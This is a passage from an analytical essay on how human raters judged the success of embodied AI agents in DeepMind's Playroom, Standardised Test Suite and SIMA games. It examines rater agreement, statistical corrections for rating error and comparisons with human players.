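Raters could all apply the one-metre limit, but they would have to estimate the distance from a first-person video, where 0.9 and 1.1 metres look much alike. The software could display the distance, but then the rater would add nothing to the code's result. It would be more useful to use code to judge the easy cases, in this example those below half a metre or at two metres or more, and to ask several people about the rest. For the ball at 1.2 metres, five out of ten people would call it near, which is more informative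 than "success" or "failure".

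## The Playroom ratings of 2020

The Playroom team collected several people's verdicts on some episodes but reduced each set to one label. The headline success rates in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* come from ratings of recorded episodes, about 10,000 for each agent, so they depend on how raters decided between yes and no after watching a video.

### From a recording to one label

In one episode the setter typed "take the white robot and place it on the bed", and the best agent found the robot and lifted it onto the bed. Suppose the instruction came 26 seconds into the episode, the average for human setters, and the robot reached the bed at 50 seconds. The episode ran for the full two minutes.

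The software first cut the recording, because the team had found that long recordings slowed raters down and required more concentration and a steadier hand. In this example, the clip would start at 26 seconds, when the setter gave the instruction, and stop 60 seconds later. If the solver had typed a message at 40 seconds, the clip would have stopped at 45 seconds.

The rater saw the solver's first-person view beside a timeline, with markers where either player had typed. Moving the mouse left or right ran the video backwards or forwards, so a rater could jump ahead, see the robot on the bed, and go back to find the moment it landed. The rater marked that moment by drawing a small spike that rose into a green area of the timeline. An episode without a spike counted as a failure.

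The software then gave each frame a one if the drawing reached the green area and a zero otherwise. An episode counted as a success if any frame had a one. If another rater had put the spike two seconds later, when the solver let go of the robot, the label would have been the same. Raters could therefore disagree about when the solver finished without lowering their measured agreement.

Raters also judged setters, using a different clip that ended at the setter's first message and lasted at most 75 seconds. That limit was long enough to include more than 95% of human setters' messages. The rater also saw the prompt and any modifier, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour", and decided whether the instruction fitted both the prompt and what the setter had seen, with setters who typed nothing counted as failing.

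### Why the team dropped graded scores

The drawing strip came from robotics. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward sketching to teach a robot new tasks. A person draws a curve whose height shows how well the robot is doing at each moment, which records more than a yes or a no. A model learns from these curves to predict rewards, and the researchers use the model to score the robot's older recordings for the new task.

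The Playroom interface could record the same kind of curve. For the white robot, one rater might draw a line that rises when the solver finds the robot, rises again when the solver picks it up, and reaches the top when the robot lands on the bed. Another might keep the line at the bottom until then, because the robot is not yet on the bed. Both raters agree that the solver succeeded, but their curves differ for most of the clip. Answering a question about a colour has no obvious halfway stage.

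The team found the curves slow to draw and hard to keep consistent between raters and between prompts. The variety of requests probably made this worse. The human setters in the Playroom typed 320,144 different messages, whereas researchers who work on one robot task can agree on what half-finished looks like.

The binary label loses information about near misses. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* says that when the best agent failed, it often did something close to what the setter had asked for. That may be true, but the labels can't confirm it, because a solver who drops the white robot beside the bed gets the same label as one who makes no attempt. Rating a few fixed stages, such as "picked up the right object", would have kept some of this information without requiring raters to draw a progress curve.

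### Success rates from recordings

To test an agent as a solver, the team replayed a human setter's movements and messages from a stored episode and let the agent respond. The team generated about 200 episodes for each type of request. The appendix lists 49 combinations of prompt and modifier, which fits the total of roughly 10,000 episodes per agent.

The team then weighted each type of request by how often it appeared in the human training data. Plain requests to lift something, which had 49,263 training episodes, counted about three and a half times as much as requests to arrange objects, which had 14,215. An agent that lifts well but arranges badly therefore scores higher than it would if every type counted equally.

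Raters judged the best agent successful in 57.02% of its episodes as solver. A version trained without replayed setters reached 46.80%, and an imitation agent with extra training in recognising objects reached 37.28%. Without that training, the imitation agent reached 20.12%, and the same agent without vision reached 2.27%. Human pairs succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, both as setters and as solvers, for instructions and questions alike.

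The gap between the blind agent's 2% and the human players' 90% is the best evidence that the raters paid attention to the videos. Raters who marked successes at random would have given both about the same score.

People also scored higher when human raters judged them than when code did. They averaged 80% on the six scripted probe tasks, which were scored by code. The raters may have been more lenient than the code, but the requests were also different. A human setter could look round the room, choose something the solver could do, and end the episode once it was done.

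An agent without vision did better as a setter, scoring 17.77%, because an instruction such as "lift the ball" is often valid even when the agent can't see the room. Each agent also played both roles. Raters judged the two sides separately, and an episode counted as a success only if both sides passed. The best agent succeeded in 39.58% of episodes and the plain imitator in 10.38%. These joint scores contain more rating error than the others because each depends on two verdicts. If each verdict were right 88% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right in only 77% of episodes.

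### How often raters matched the majority

For a subset of episodes, the team collected more than one verdict and compared each with the majority label. When people played, individual verdicts matched the majority 87.56% of the time for solvers and 91.88% for setters, according to the main text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. A table in the paper's appendix swaps the two figures.

The table is probably right. The margin of error is 0.22 points for the lower figure and 0.05 for the higher one, which implies that the higher figure is based on at least ten times as many verdicts. The team needed many ratings of human solvers to train an automatic evaluator that judged only solvers. Setters are also harder to judge, because the rater has to work out what the setter had seen and may have to decide whether ignoring a modifier that begins "Try to" is a failure.

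Here are the figures for solvers, as the appendix gives them. Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight.

| Solver | Judged successful | Verdicts matching the majority | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | over 90% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Best agent | 57.0% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Version without replayed setters | 46.8% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| Imitator with extra training | 37.3% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
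| Plain imitator | 20.1% | 94.1% | 89.9% |
| Plain imitator without vision | 2.3% | 98.2% | 84.3% |

The raters agreed most often about the agent without vision, mostly because it hardly ever succeeded. Someone who marked all its episodes as failures would match the majority about 97.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy for this agent is the lowest in the table, though with so few successes the margin of error is about four points.

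The last two columns also allow a rough estimate of where raters disagreed. If the episodes with several ratings had the same success rate as the rest, individual verdicts on the blind agent matched about 99% of the failures but only 70% of the successes. Perhaps its few successes were accidents that only some raters accepted.

For human solvers, the same calculation with a success rate of 93% gives agreement with the majority of about 92% for successes and 84% for failures. So when the majority decided that a person had failed, roughly one verdict in six was still "success". Failures were so rare that this high level of dissent barely affects the overall figure of 91.88%.

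### Three raters tossing coins

All these figures make the raters look more reliable than they are, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Suppose three raters ignore the video and each vote by tossing a fair coin. There are eight equally likely results. In two of them, all three votes match the majority. In the other six, two votes match and one doesn't. That makes 18 matching votes out of 24, or 75%.

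If three people rated each episode, coin tossing would give 75% rather than 50%, so 87.56% is 12.56 points above chance. The paper doesn't give the number of raters per episode. It mentions only "multiple annotations" for a subset, and its rule that a tie counts as a failure implies that some episodes had an even number of raters.

The number affects both the coin-toss figure and the label. The last column below assumes that raters are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently.

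| Raters per episode | Coin-toss votes that match the label | Real successes that get the label "success" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% |
| 3 | 75% | 97% |
| 4 | 69% | 95% |
| 5 | 69% | 99% |

Two raters are worse than one at recognising a success, because a tie counts as a failure and so one mistaken "failure" rating is enough to fail the episode. If the team applied this rule to its success rates, an agent whose episodes mostly had two raters would look worse than an equally good agent whose episodes had three.

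It is possible to work backwards from agreement to accuracy, with some assumptions. Let three raters each be right with probability c, again independently. A vote fails to match the majority only when the other two raters both disagree with it, which gives

agreement = 1 − c(1 − c)

With c = 0.5, this gives the 75% agreement of raters who toss coins. An agreement of 91.88% corresponds to raters who are right 91% of the time, and their majority label would be right in about 98% of episodes. An agreement of 87.56% corresponds to raters who are right 85% of the time, and their majority label would be right in about 94% of episodes.

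Those are good results, but the formula gives the same agreement if c is 9% instead of 91%, because raters who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as raters who are nearly always right. The Playroom raters are very unlikely to be wrong that often in general, but they could easily be on one kind of episode, such as the count that misses a chair round the corner, where their mistakes are far from independent.

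Comparing the raters with a fair coin also makes them look too good on episodes in which people played. Three raters who never watched the video but marked 93% of episodes as successes at random would match the majority 93.5% of the time, more often than the real raters did. Their balanced accuracy would be about 81%, against 88.2% for the real raters. If there were three raters per episode, the real ones recognised something that random marking would miss, but their lead over it is much smaller than 88.2% alone would suggest.

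A simple remedy is to compare each rater with the majority of the others. With four raters per episode, a rater who answered by coin toss would match the majority of the other three only 50% of the time.

This remedy removes the effect of the rater's own vote, but the majority can still be wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the labels that language models gave to texts with those of three human coders. Although the models had no vote in the human majority, they agreed with it more than with individual coders, by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Voting presumably cancels out some individual mistakes. But according to the paper, higher agreement need not mean more accurate labels, because a majority can override a defensible minority interpretation.

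The outvoted Playroom ratings probably include both careless mistakes and defensible interpretations. The team could have begun to separate the two by showing some raters the same episodes again a few weeks later, since a rater is less likely to repeat a careless mistake than a considered opinion about what "near" means.

### What the live trials add

For the live evaluation, the team collected 27,895 episodes across four agents. The best agent succeeded in 59.01% of them, with 60.10% on instructions and 57.25% on questions. The other agents' live scores were also close to their scores from recordings, and the ranking was the same. (The team soon improved on this. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports a success rate of 75% for its next agent with people who weren't trying to trip it up.)

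The live score is two points higher than the 57.02% from recordings. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points, so the gap is probably real, though small. The team suggests the gap arises because a live setter can react to the solver, for example by stepping out of its way. Another possible reason is that people tend to give easier instructions to weaker agents, as *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes.

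Raters also judged the live episodes from recordings, using the same interface as before. The setter's key press could not serve as a verdict, because the setter might have been satisfied or might have given up.

For simple requests, replacing a live setter with a recording changed the success rate very little, which supports the use of replayed setters. Recordings also save a lot of time because the software can generate many episodes at once and raters can skip through them.

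The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether the raters were right, because any bias they had would affect both scores. If the raters accept every real success and also 15% of the failures, an agent that really succeeds half the time will score 57.5% by either method. The two scores will agree perfectly, but both will be 7.5 points too high. The comparison also uses averages over different episodes, so it can't show whether a particular verdict would have changed.

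A recorded setter can't respond to the agent, so the team left out two prompts, "hand me" and "do two things in a row". The setter would reach for an object where the original solver had stood, and might give a second instruction before the agent had finished the first. The team kept other prompts, such as asking the solver to stand in a certain position relative to the setter, although the setter might walk away at the wrong moment. It also accepted that the setter would sometimes get in the agent's way or disturb an object. It considered such cases very rare, and they could only lower the agent's score.

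Requests for clarification are a more serious gap. When there are two objects next to the magenta table, a sensible solver might type "which one?" A live setter can answer, unlike a recorded one. But if the rule about the solver's first message also applied to live recordings, as the appendix implies, a solver that asked a useful question would usually fail under both methods. The two scores could match closely partly because solvers got no credit for conversation under either method.

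The setters knew what they had meant, so the live trials could have provided a separate check on the raters if the team had given the setters one key for success and another for failure.

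## The Standardised Test Suite of 2022

In its next round of live evaluation, the Playroom team did ask setters to report after each interaction whether the agent had succeeded, according to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. The team regarded these live scores as its best measure of an agent. However, the scores took a long time to collect and were hard to compare between agents.

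*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* introduced the Standardised Test Suite, which puts every agent into the same recorded situations. Raters then judge the results from video.

### From a recorded scenario to a score

The scenarios come from recordings of two people playing together in the Playhouse. The team searched a month of recordings that it had kept out of training and chose ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting, arranging objects and answering yes/no questions. It used intuition to pick scenarios of varying difficulty, including easy ones so that the scores would also tell weaker agents apart.

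In one scenario, the setter typed "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". To test an agent, the software restores the original house and replays the recording up to a takeover point. During the replay the agent receives the images and messages that the human solver received, while the software makes its avatar repeat the human's movements. The agent then starts the task in the same place as the person did, having seen the same rooms. (In 2020 the team had replayed only the setter, and the agent moved freely from the beginning.)

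The agent takes control at the takeover point, here just after the instruction, and keeps it for a fixed length of time. The setter's avatar stands still from then on, so two-way dialogue is impossible. The team can also place the takeover later, for example when the human solver has already reached the right shelf.

The software records the replay and the agent's attempt as a new episode. A rater skips through the video and marks the first success or failure. One agent succeeded by picking up the pillow and touching the correct candle with it. Another failed because it picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. That agent had evidently understood some of the words, but it received no partial credit.

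Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, because its choice of actions is partly random. With 16 categories of ten scenarios each, this gives 1,600 attempts. The agent's score is the percentage of attempts that raters marked as successes, and the team ranks agents by this score. Each scenario can add up to 0.625 percentage points to the score, and each category up to 6.25. All categories therefore count equally, whereas in 2020 common types of request counted for more.

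The team calculated its margins of error across all 1,600 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be at most 1.25 points. But ten attempts to touch the same candle provide less information about an agent than one attempt at each of ten different tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds in half the scenarios and always fails in the other half. Its score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of how often it would follow new instructions successfully, the same as if it had tried each scenario once.

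### What fixed scenarios control

The team did not publish how much live setters shift towards easier instructions when an agent is weak, but an invented example shows how the shift can affect scores. A strong agent succeeds at 80% of easy instructions and 50% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 60% and 20%. If both receive equal numbers of easy and hard instructions, they score 65% and 40%. If setters notice that the weak agent is struggling and make 80% of its instructions easy, it scores 52%. The gap between the agents falls from 25 points to 13 even though every verdict is correct.

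Scores also varied between setters and between sessions with the same setter. The team evaluated each agent over about 2,200 live episodes, which averages out much of this variation if the agents get a similar mix of setters. The shift towards easier instructions remains, because it depends on the agent.

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) studied a different game, in which people typed instructions to an agent that moved around collecting cards. The researchers retrained the agent after each of eleven rounds. Over that time, the share of instructions that named a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while the share that named several cards, a harder task, fell from 6.5% to 3.7%.

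To measure how much of the improvement came from players adapting, the researchers then ran the first and last agents side by side. They assigned the agents to games at random and did not tell players which one they had. The first agent's score rose from 66.7% originally to 70.4%, although the agent was unchanged. The last agent scored 83.6%. The researchers attribute roughly a fifth of the total improvement to players adapting. That estimate is uncertain, because a difference of 3.7 points between samples of 800 and 400 instructions could be due to chance. The change in what people asked for is better evidence that players adapted, since the experiment collected more than 46,000 instructions.

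Random, blind assignment prevents the most experienced players from all getting the same agent. But a player can still notice after two failed instructions that an agent is weak, and ask it for something simpler. Fixed scenarios prevent this because the setter typed the instruction to somebody other than the agent being tested.

Giving every agent the same instructions is fair to the agents, but it also preserves any faults in the wording. Abramson and colleagues later compiled a harder set of 162 scenarios, which *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) lists word for word. The set includes "Stand far from me" and "Arrange 3 objects in ascending order rule in living room". A rater judging the first of these still has to decide how far away is far.

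Reusing the same scenarios carries another risk. The team tested more than 500 agents on the suite. Even if no agent trains on the scenarios, a team that keeps whichever changes raise the score will partly select agents that happen to suit those 160 situations. The team planned to add scenarios in numbered versions and keep scoring agents on the old ones too.

The harder set shows why new scenarios are useful. The team took the hard scenarios from episodes in which people had tried to challenge an agent. It then compared agents trained with replayed human setters to agents trained with setters that were themselves trained agents. The two groups did equally well in live evaluation and on the original scenarios, but the group trained with artificial setters did significantly worse on the hard ones. A test that disagrees with live evaluation is therefore not necessarily wrong, since live evaluation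 failed to detect a real difference here.

### Agreement with live evaluation

The team checked how similarly three cheaper measures and live evaluation ranked the same agents. The last column below is an estimate of how often each measure would rank two agents in the same order as live evaluation (chance is 50%), assuming scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation | Pairs in the same order |
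|---|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | about 81% |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 | about 73% |
| Log probabilities | 0.46 | about 66% |

Log probabilities measure how much probability the agent assigned to the actions that people took in recordings it had not trained on. They take almost no compute, but they give every moment the same weight. Players in the Playhouse recordings were idle for 69% of the time on average, so an agent can improve its score by predicting idleness well, while choosing the right pillow when the task depends on it hardly changes the score.

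Scripted probe tasks test behaviour directly but cover only a few kinds. In the later work, the team trained an agent using the probes' code as its reward. That agent did well on the probes but poorly on the harder scenarios, where the instructions came from people.

The suite's lead over the probes is uncertain because the team compared few agents, probably about 19 judging from the published p-values. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the probes. The team had also deliberately handicapped some of the agents by removing vision or using only a sixteenth of the training data. Almost any reasonable test would rank these agents near the bottom, which raises the correlation. Choosing between two good agents is harder, and a test's accuracy matters most for those choices.

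The correlation of 0.81 is a partial check on the raters that was missing in 2020, because this time the setters gave the live verdicts. The setters and the suite's raters ranked the agents similarly, though individual verdicts could still be wrong.

The suite also needed less than a sixth of the human hours of live evaluation. About 2,200 live episodes of five minutes each add up to 183 hours of play. If the saving applies to that figure, the suite takes at most 30 hours per agent, or a little over a minute for each attempt. In practice, the team used 25% fewer raters and tested 5.5 times as many agents a month. Choosing the scenarios took extra work, but only once. The suite can also test agents too slow to respond in real time during live evaluation, including the team's largest.

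### The audit of 100 failures

In its review of 100 failed human attempts, the team gave each one a main cause.

| Source | Cause | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or not paying attention | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater | Was too strict | 15 |
| Rater | Faced an ambiguous case | 15 |
| Rater | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

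The reviewers traced 59 failures to players and 41 to raters. The most common cause was that the player did nothing. If the sample is typical, these attempts make up nearly 7% of all human episodes, and leaving them out would raise the average human score from 73% to about 78%.

The division of blame between players and raters is partly a matter of opinion. The reviewers blamed players who did not rotate an object fully, but blamed raters who rejected a potted plant lying on its side. Both descriptions could fit the same episode. The ambiguous cases, mostly disputes over shades of colour or hidden objects, count against the raters in this table, although careful raters could have disagreed about them. Only the 11 plain mistakes are clearly wrong verdicts. In a sample of 100, that is consistent with a true share of about 6% to 19%.

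Because the sample contained only attempts marked as failures, it also leaves the true success rate uncertain. Imagine 1,000 human attempts, with 730 marked as successes and 270 as failures. If 11% of the failures are plain mistakes, about 30 of them were really successes. The true number of successes then depends on the 730 that nobody reviewed:

- If all 730 are correct, players succeeded 760 times.
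- If 30 of them were really failures, players succeeded 730 times. The published score is exactly right even though 60 verdicts are wrong.
- If 100 of them were really failures, players succeeded only 660 times.

The audit fits all of these equally well. Correcting only the 30 mistaken failures could therefore make the score less accurate. The team would have needed to review a random sample of successes as well, which would have taken about the same amount of work.

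### Average and expert players

The paper claims that experts come close to 100% on the suite but shows no data for this. It also does not report how many experts there were, how the team chose them or who rated their attempts.

The audit makes part of this claim plausible. The reviewers traced 59% of failures to players, and skilled players could avoid these by making a genuine attempt every time, handling objects well and finishing within the limit. That would recover 16 of the missing 27 points and bring the score to 89%. The reviewers blamed raters for the other 11 points. For experts to get close to 100%, raters must also have judged them more favourably than they judged average players.

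That could well happen without anybody cheating. Even a strict rater would pass an episode in which every plant is upright, and raters are less likely to misjudge a quick, tidy performance. The team may also have checked the experts' episodes itself. Less favourably, it may have identified the experts by their high scores on these same scenarios. Some of those players would have been lucky, and would probably score lower on new attempts.

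The difference matters because the team reported that its agents had roughly reached average human performance. An agent that scores 73% has matched people who sometimes didn't try and whom raters sometimes wrongly failed. It may still perform far worse than a competent person. To measure that gap, the team would have to select experts by their performance on one set of scenarios, test them on another, and publish the verdicts.

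### How rater error changes the scores

Raters came close to 90% balanced accuracy on the reference episodes, for which the team knew the correct verdicts. The team concluded that rating errors added little variance to its results.

Rating errors can also shift the average score, in addition to adding variance. Suppose raters judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, and an agent succeeds in 60 out of 100 episodes. The raters pass 54 of the 60 successes and 4 of the 40 failures, so the agent scores 58%. A second agent that succeeds in 40 out of 100 episodes gets 36 correct passes and 6 mistaken ones, so it scores 42%. The measured gap between the agents is 16 points instead of the true 20, and collecting more ratings of the same quality, one per episode, will not correct this error.

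In general, the observed score p depends on the true success rate θ, the share a of successes judged correctly, and the share b of failures judged correctly:

p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the first agent, this is (0.58 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.8, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in medicine. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers, and the same algebra works for human raters.

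The denominator, a + b − 1, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. With 90% balanced accuracy it is 0.8, so every measured gap is 80% of the true gap. But balanced accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a score is too high or too low. All three kinds of rater below have a balanced accuracy of 90%.

| Successes judged correctly | Failures judged correctly | True 40% appears as | True 60% appears as | Observed 73% corrects to |
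|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 42% | 58% | 79% |
| 98% | 82% | 50% | 66% | 69% |
| 82% | 98% | 34% | 50% | 89% |

The average human player's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 69% to 89%, depending on whether the raters were lenient or strict. The paper gives only the balanced figure, but the audit helps narrow the range. If the raters were lenient, as in the second row, about 5% of the human attempts marked as failures would really be successes. The share would be 29% if they were evenly accurate and 59% if they were strict. The reviewers found a share of 11% when counting only plain mistakes, 26% when adding over-strict verdicts, and 41% when adding ambiguous cases as well. If over-strict verdicts count as errors, the evenly accurate raters in the first row fit best, which would put the true human rate near 79%.

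This estimate assumes that raters are as accurate on ordinary episodes as on reference episodes, which may not be true. The team must be sure of the correct verdict on a reference episode, so an episode in which the ball lies a debatable distance from the bed is a poor candidate. If the team mostly chose clear cases, 90% is too optimistic for the rest. Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction is valid only if the accuracy figures also hold for the data being corrected.

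The correction also requires enough reference episodes of both kinds. In the medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study used to check the test included only 32 people without HIV.

For an agent that scores 58% on the suite, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points if the 1,600 attempts are treated as independent. If the team had measured its raters' accuracy on 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the corrected score of 60% would have a margin of about 6 points. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with around ten reference items of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. For a strong agent, that is usually known successes, because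 most of its episodes are successes.

### When rankings survive

Researchers who only want to know which agent is better can often skip the correction. If raters are equally accurate for every agent, and better than chance, their errors shrink the differences between the agents' expected scores but don't change the ranking. At 90% balanced accuracy, detecting a given difference takes about 1.6 times as many episodes as it would with perfect raters.

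Raters can rank two agents in the wrong order when one agent's attempts are harder to judge than the other's. Suppose agent A actually succeeds 60% of the time and its failures are obvious, so raters judge 90% of its successes and 90% of its failures correctly. They would give it a score of 58%. Agent B actually succeeds 57% of the time, but its failures are near misses, such as touching the correct candle with the wrong pillow. If raters recognise 90% of B's successes but only 80% of its failures, its score is 0.9 × 57% + 0.2 × 43%, or 59.9%, which puts it ahead of A.

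Applying the same correction to both agents widens B's false lead. If the team assumes 90% accuracy throughout, A's score becomes 60% and B's 62.4%, so the lead grows from 1.9 points to 2.4. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that the less accurate an AI judge is, the more a shared correction magnifies the error. In one of his tests, two language models answered biology questions, and the corrected scores put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. For one of the AI judges in that test, a + b − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

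Human raters of embodied agents are much better than that, but their accuracy also varies. In the 2020 Playroom ratings, balanced accuracy against the majority label ranged from 84% to 90% depending on the agent. If agents actually succeed about 60% of the time, a five-point difference in the share of failures raters catch moves the score by two points. This would not overturn the suite's finding that agents do better with vision than without, but it could reverse the order of two good agents whose scores are two points apart. To rule that out, the team would need reference episodes taken from each agent's own attempts, including its near misses.

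## Raters of agents in video games: SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind built the Playroom itself, so its researchers could write code that looked up the position of every ball. They had no such access to No Man's Sky, a commercial game about exploring planets, or to Valheim, a Viking survival game. These games track quests and inventories, but their makers did not design them to report whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction, and an outside evaluator usually cannot read their internal state. SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, plays them as a person would, using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Human raters often had to judge from the same screen whether it had completed a task.

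Testing is also slower in commercial games because, according to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, the team started its tests from saved games, which take much longer to load than a research environment. Each trained version of the agent attempted each of these tasks only once, compared with ten attempts per scenario in the Standardised Test Suite, so wrongly judging one success a failure changes that version's score on the task from 100% to 0%.

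### Simulator state, on-screen text and human judges

The 2024 evaluation covered 1,485 tasks in seven environments. The team used three kinds of evidence to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

| Evidence | Environments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | DeepMind's Playhouse, WorldLab and Construction Lab | "lift the green cube" |
| On-screen text | No Man's Sky and Valheim | "collect wood" |
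| Human judges | Commercial games, for tasks with no automatic signal | "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay" |

Some games display a message when the player collects a resource or finishes a quest. Software can read this message, sometimes together with the keys the agent pressed, and cheaply judge success without relying on anyone's opinion. But most instructions don't trigger a message when completed, so human raters judged the tasks that software could not. They probably disagreed about these more often than they would have about a task like collecting wood.

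The team chose tasks for the judges by combining a list of common English verbs with verbs that had come up during play. Some of the resulting tasks are as simple as "turn left". Another, "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing", is hard to judge from a video because the first SIMA could not produce text. A judge could see the agent open both recipes but could not tell whether it had compared them.

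### Who the judges were

Typically five judges rated each SIMA video. They had at least 16 hours of play, often built up over several weeks. This experience helps with an instruction such as "use the analysis visor", but much less with "turn left". The team did not publish any test of the judges' accuracy, so there is no evidence on whether 16 hours is too little or more than enough. The team could have tested this by asking people with no experience, 16 hours and 100 hours to rate the same reference episodes.

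Judges had to fail an episode if the agent did something irrelevant first. Similarly, on many tasks in the research environments, touching a distractor object meant immediate failure. The code listed those distractors, whereas the judges had to decide for themselves what was irrelevant. Experience with a game may have made them stricter, because someone who knows where to find a command will see opening the wrong menu as needless, while a newcomer might see it as a reasonable search.

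### Expert players at 60%

The team also compared SIMA with people on additional No Man's Sky tasks, ranging from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The human players knew the game from recording training data for the project. The same judges rated people and agents under the same rules, and nobody told the judges when they were rating people.

The human players succeeded on 60% of the tasks, SIMA on 34%, and a version of SIMA that never received the instruction on 11%. On a scale where 0 is the score of the version without instructions and 100 is the players' score, SIMA scores 47.

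Not telling the judges who is playing makes the human score more credible, because judges who know that a person is playing may assume that the person understood the instruction and give them the benefit of the doubt. Some judges may still have been able to tell, because people who have spent weeks with a game might recognise how a human moves the mouse. The team could have checked by asking the judges to guess who was playing.

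Some of the human failures seem to have come from the rule against irrelevant actions. When told to "recharge the mining beam", a player first opened the starship menu and did something there. When told to "mine oxygen", a player entered analysis mode after scanning. These actions are weak evidence that a player misunderstood the instruction, and a few seconds in the wrong menu hardly make an agent less useful.

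The team did not publish how many failures were of this kind. The 60% therefore measures only how often judges thought expert players had reached the goal without a detour, not how often the players reached it. The rule could also have widened or narrowed the 26-point gap, depending on whether people or SIMA made more detours before succeeding. With little extra work, the judges could have recorded separately whether the player reached the goal and whether the player went straight to it.

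### How the evaluation changed for SIMA 2

DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 and published its technical report in December. The agent is built around a Gemini language model and can answer in words. People rated its attempts at tasks in six commercial games: Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim and Wobbly Life. Programs that read the screen evaluated other tasks in those games and in Space Engineers and ASKA.

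The team collected five independent ratings of each video and used human ratings to calibrate an automated judge. The technical report, *SIMA 2*, does not include a minimum number of hours for raters or the rule about irrelevant actions, so it is unclear whether either still applied. The team did not report whether raters knew when they were watching people rather than the agent.

The programmed checks became stricter in three ways:

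- Where it made sense, the text on the screen had to stay there for several seconds. An agent that flicked through every menu would no longer pass for having opened the right one.
- In some tasks, the agent failed if it performed too many actions after reaching the goal. This tests whether it knows that it has finished.
- More tasks consisted of a sequence of instructions, and the agent had to complete every one. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete a sequence of three only 51% of the time.

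The first change addresses the problem illustrated by the ball that touches the bed and rolls away. Together, the changes made the programmed tasks much harder, and the original SIMA's score on them fell. In its announcement of *SIMA 2*, DeepMind warns that its score for the original agent comes from this harder set. That score, 31%, can't be compared with the 34% from No Man's Sky in 2024.

### People against the clock

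For the games used in training, the team recruited people who had already played them. These players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and often ran out of time. The team attributed this to inattention at the start, connection delays, and the difficulty of operating game controls as fluidly as the agent does. It therefore also reported human performance without the time limit, as a rough upper bound.

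A rater can correctly fail a player who finishes half a second after the time limit, but that failure is weak evidence of whether the player understood the task. People did substantially better without the time limit in the combat tasks, which include hunting a deer in Valheim.

Players also ended an episode when they thought they had succeeded, so the team could compare the players' verdicts with the raters'. If a player thought the task was done but most raters called it a failure, either the player or the raters had misjudged it, or the instruction was unclear. The team did not publish this comparison, although it would have shown which instructions led to disagreement.

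The agent had not seen ASKA or MineDojo (a set of Minecraft tasks) in training, so the team wanted people who were also new to the games. People were no longer beginners after two or three tasks, so the team counted only first attempts. On a subset of the tasks, the newcomers succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in MineDojo. Programs judged these attempts, so the low scores can't be due to strict raters.

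### SIMA 2's results

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives overall success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for the original SIMA and 71% for people. These rates also cover tasks that humans did not rate. The team published the results for human-rated tasks as bar charts without exact numbers, and said SIMA 2 roughly doubled the original agent's success rate and nearly closed the gap with people in many games.

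The programmed checks gave similar results. This is some evidence that the raters did not have a large bias towards fluent or confident-looking play, which would probably have made SIMA 2 look better on the human-rated tasks than on the others. But the two sets contained different tasks, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden a bias. Asking raters to judge a few hundred videos that already had a programmed verdict would have been a better test.

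The team warned against comparing SIMA 2 and people too directly, because people were more likely to fail by running out of time and agents by searching badly. Two players with the same score may therefore have quite different problems, which a success-or-failure verdict does not show.

DeepMind has published little about SIMA 2's performance since. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) credits SIMA 2 with "human-like play" but gives no new scores or information about raters.

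### Game tests without raters

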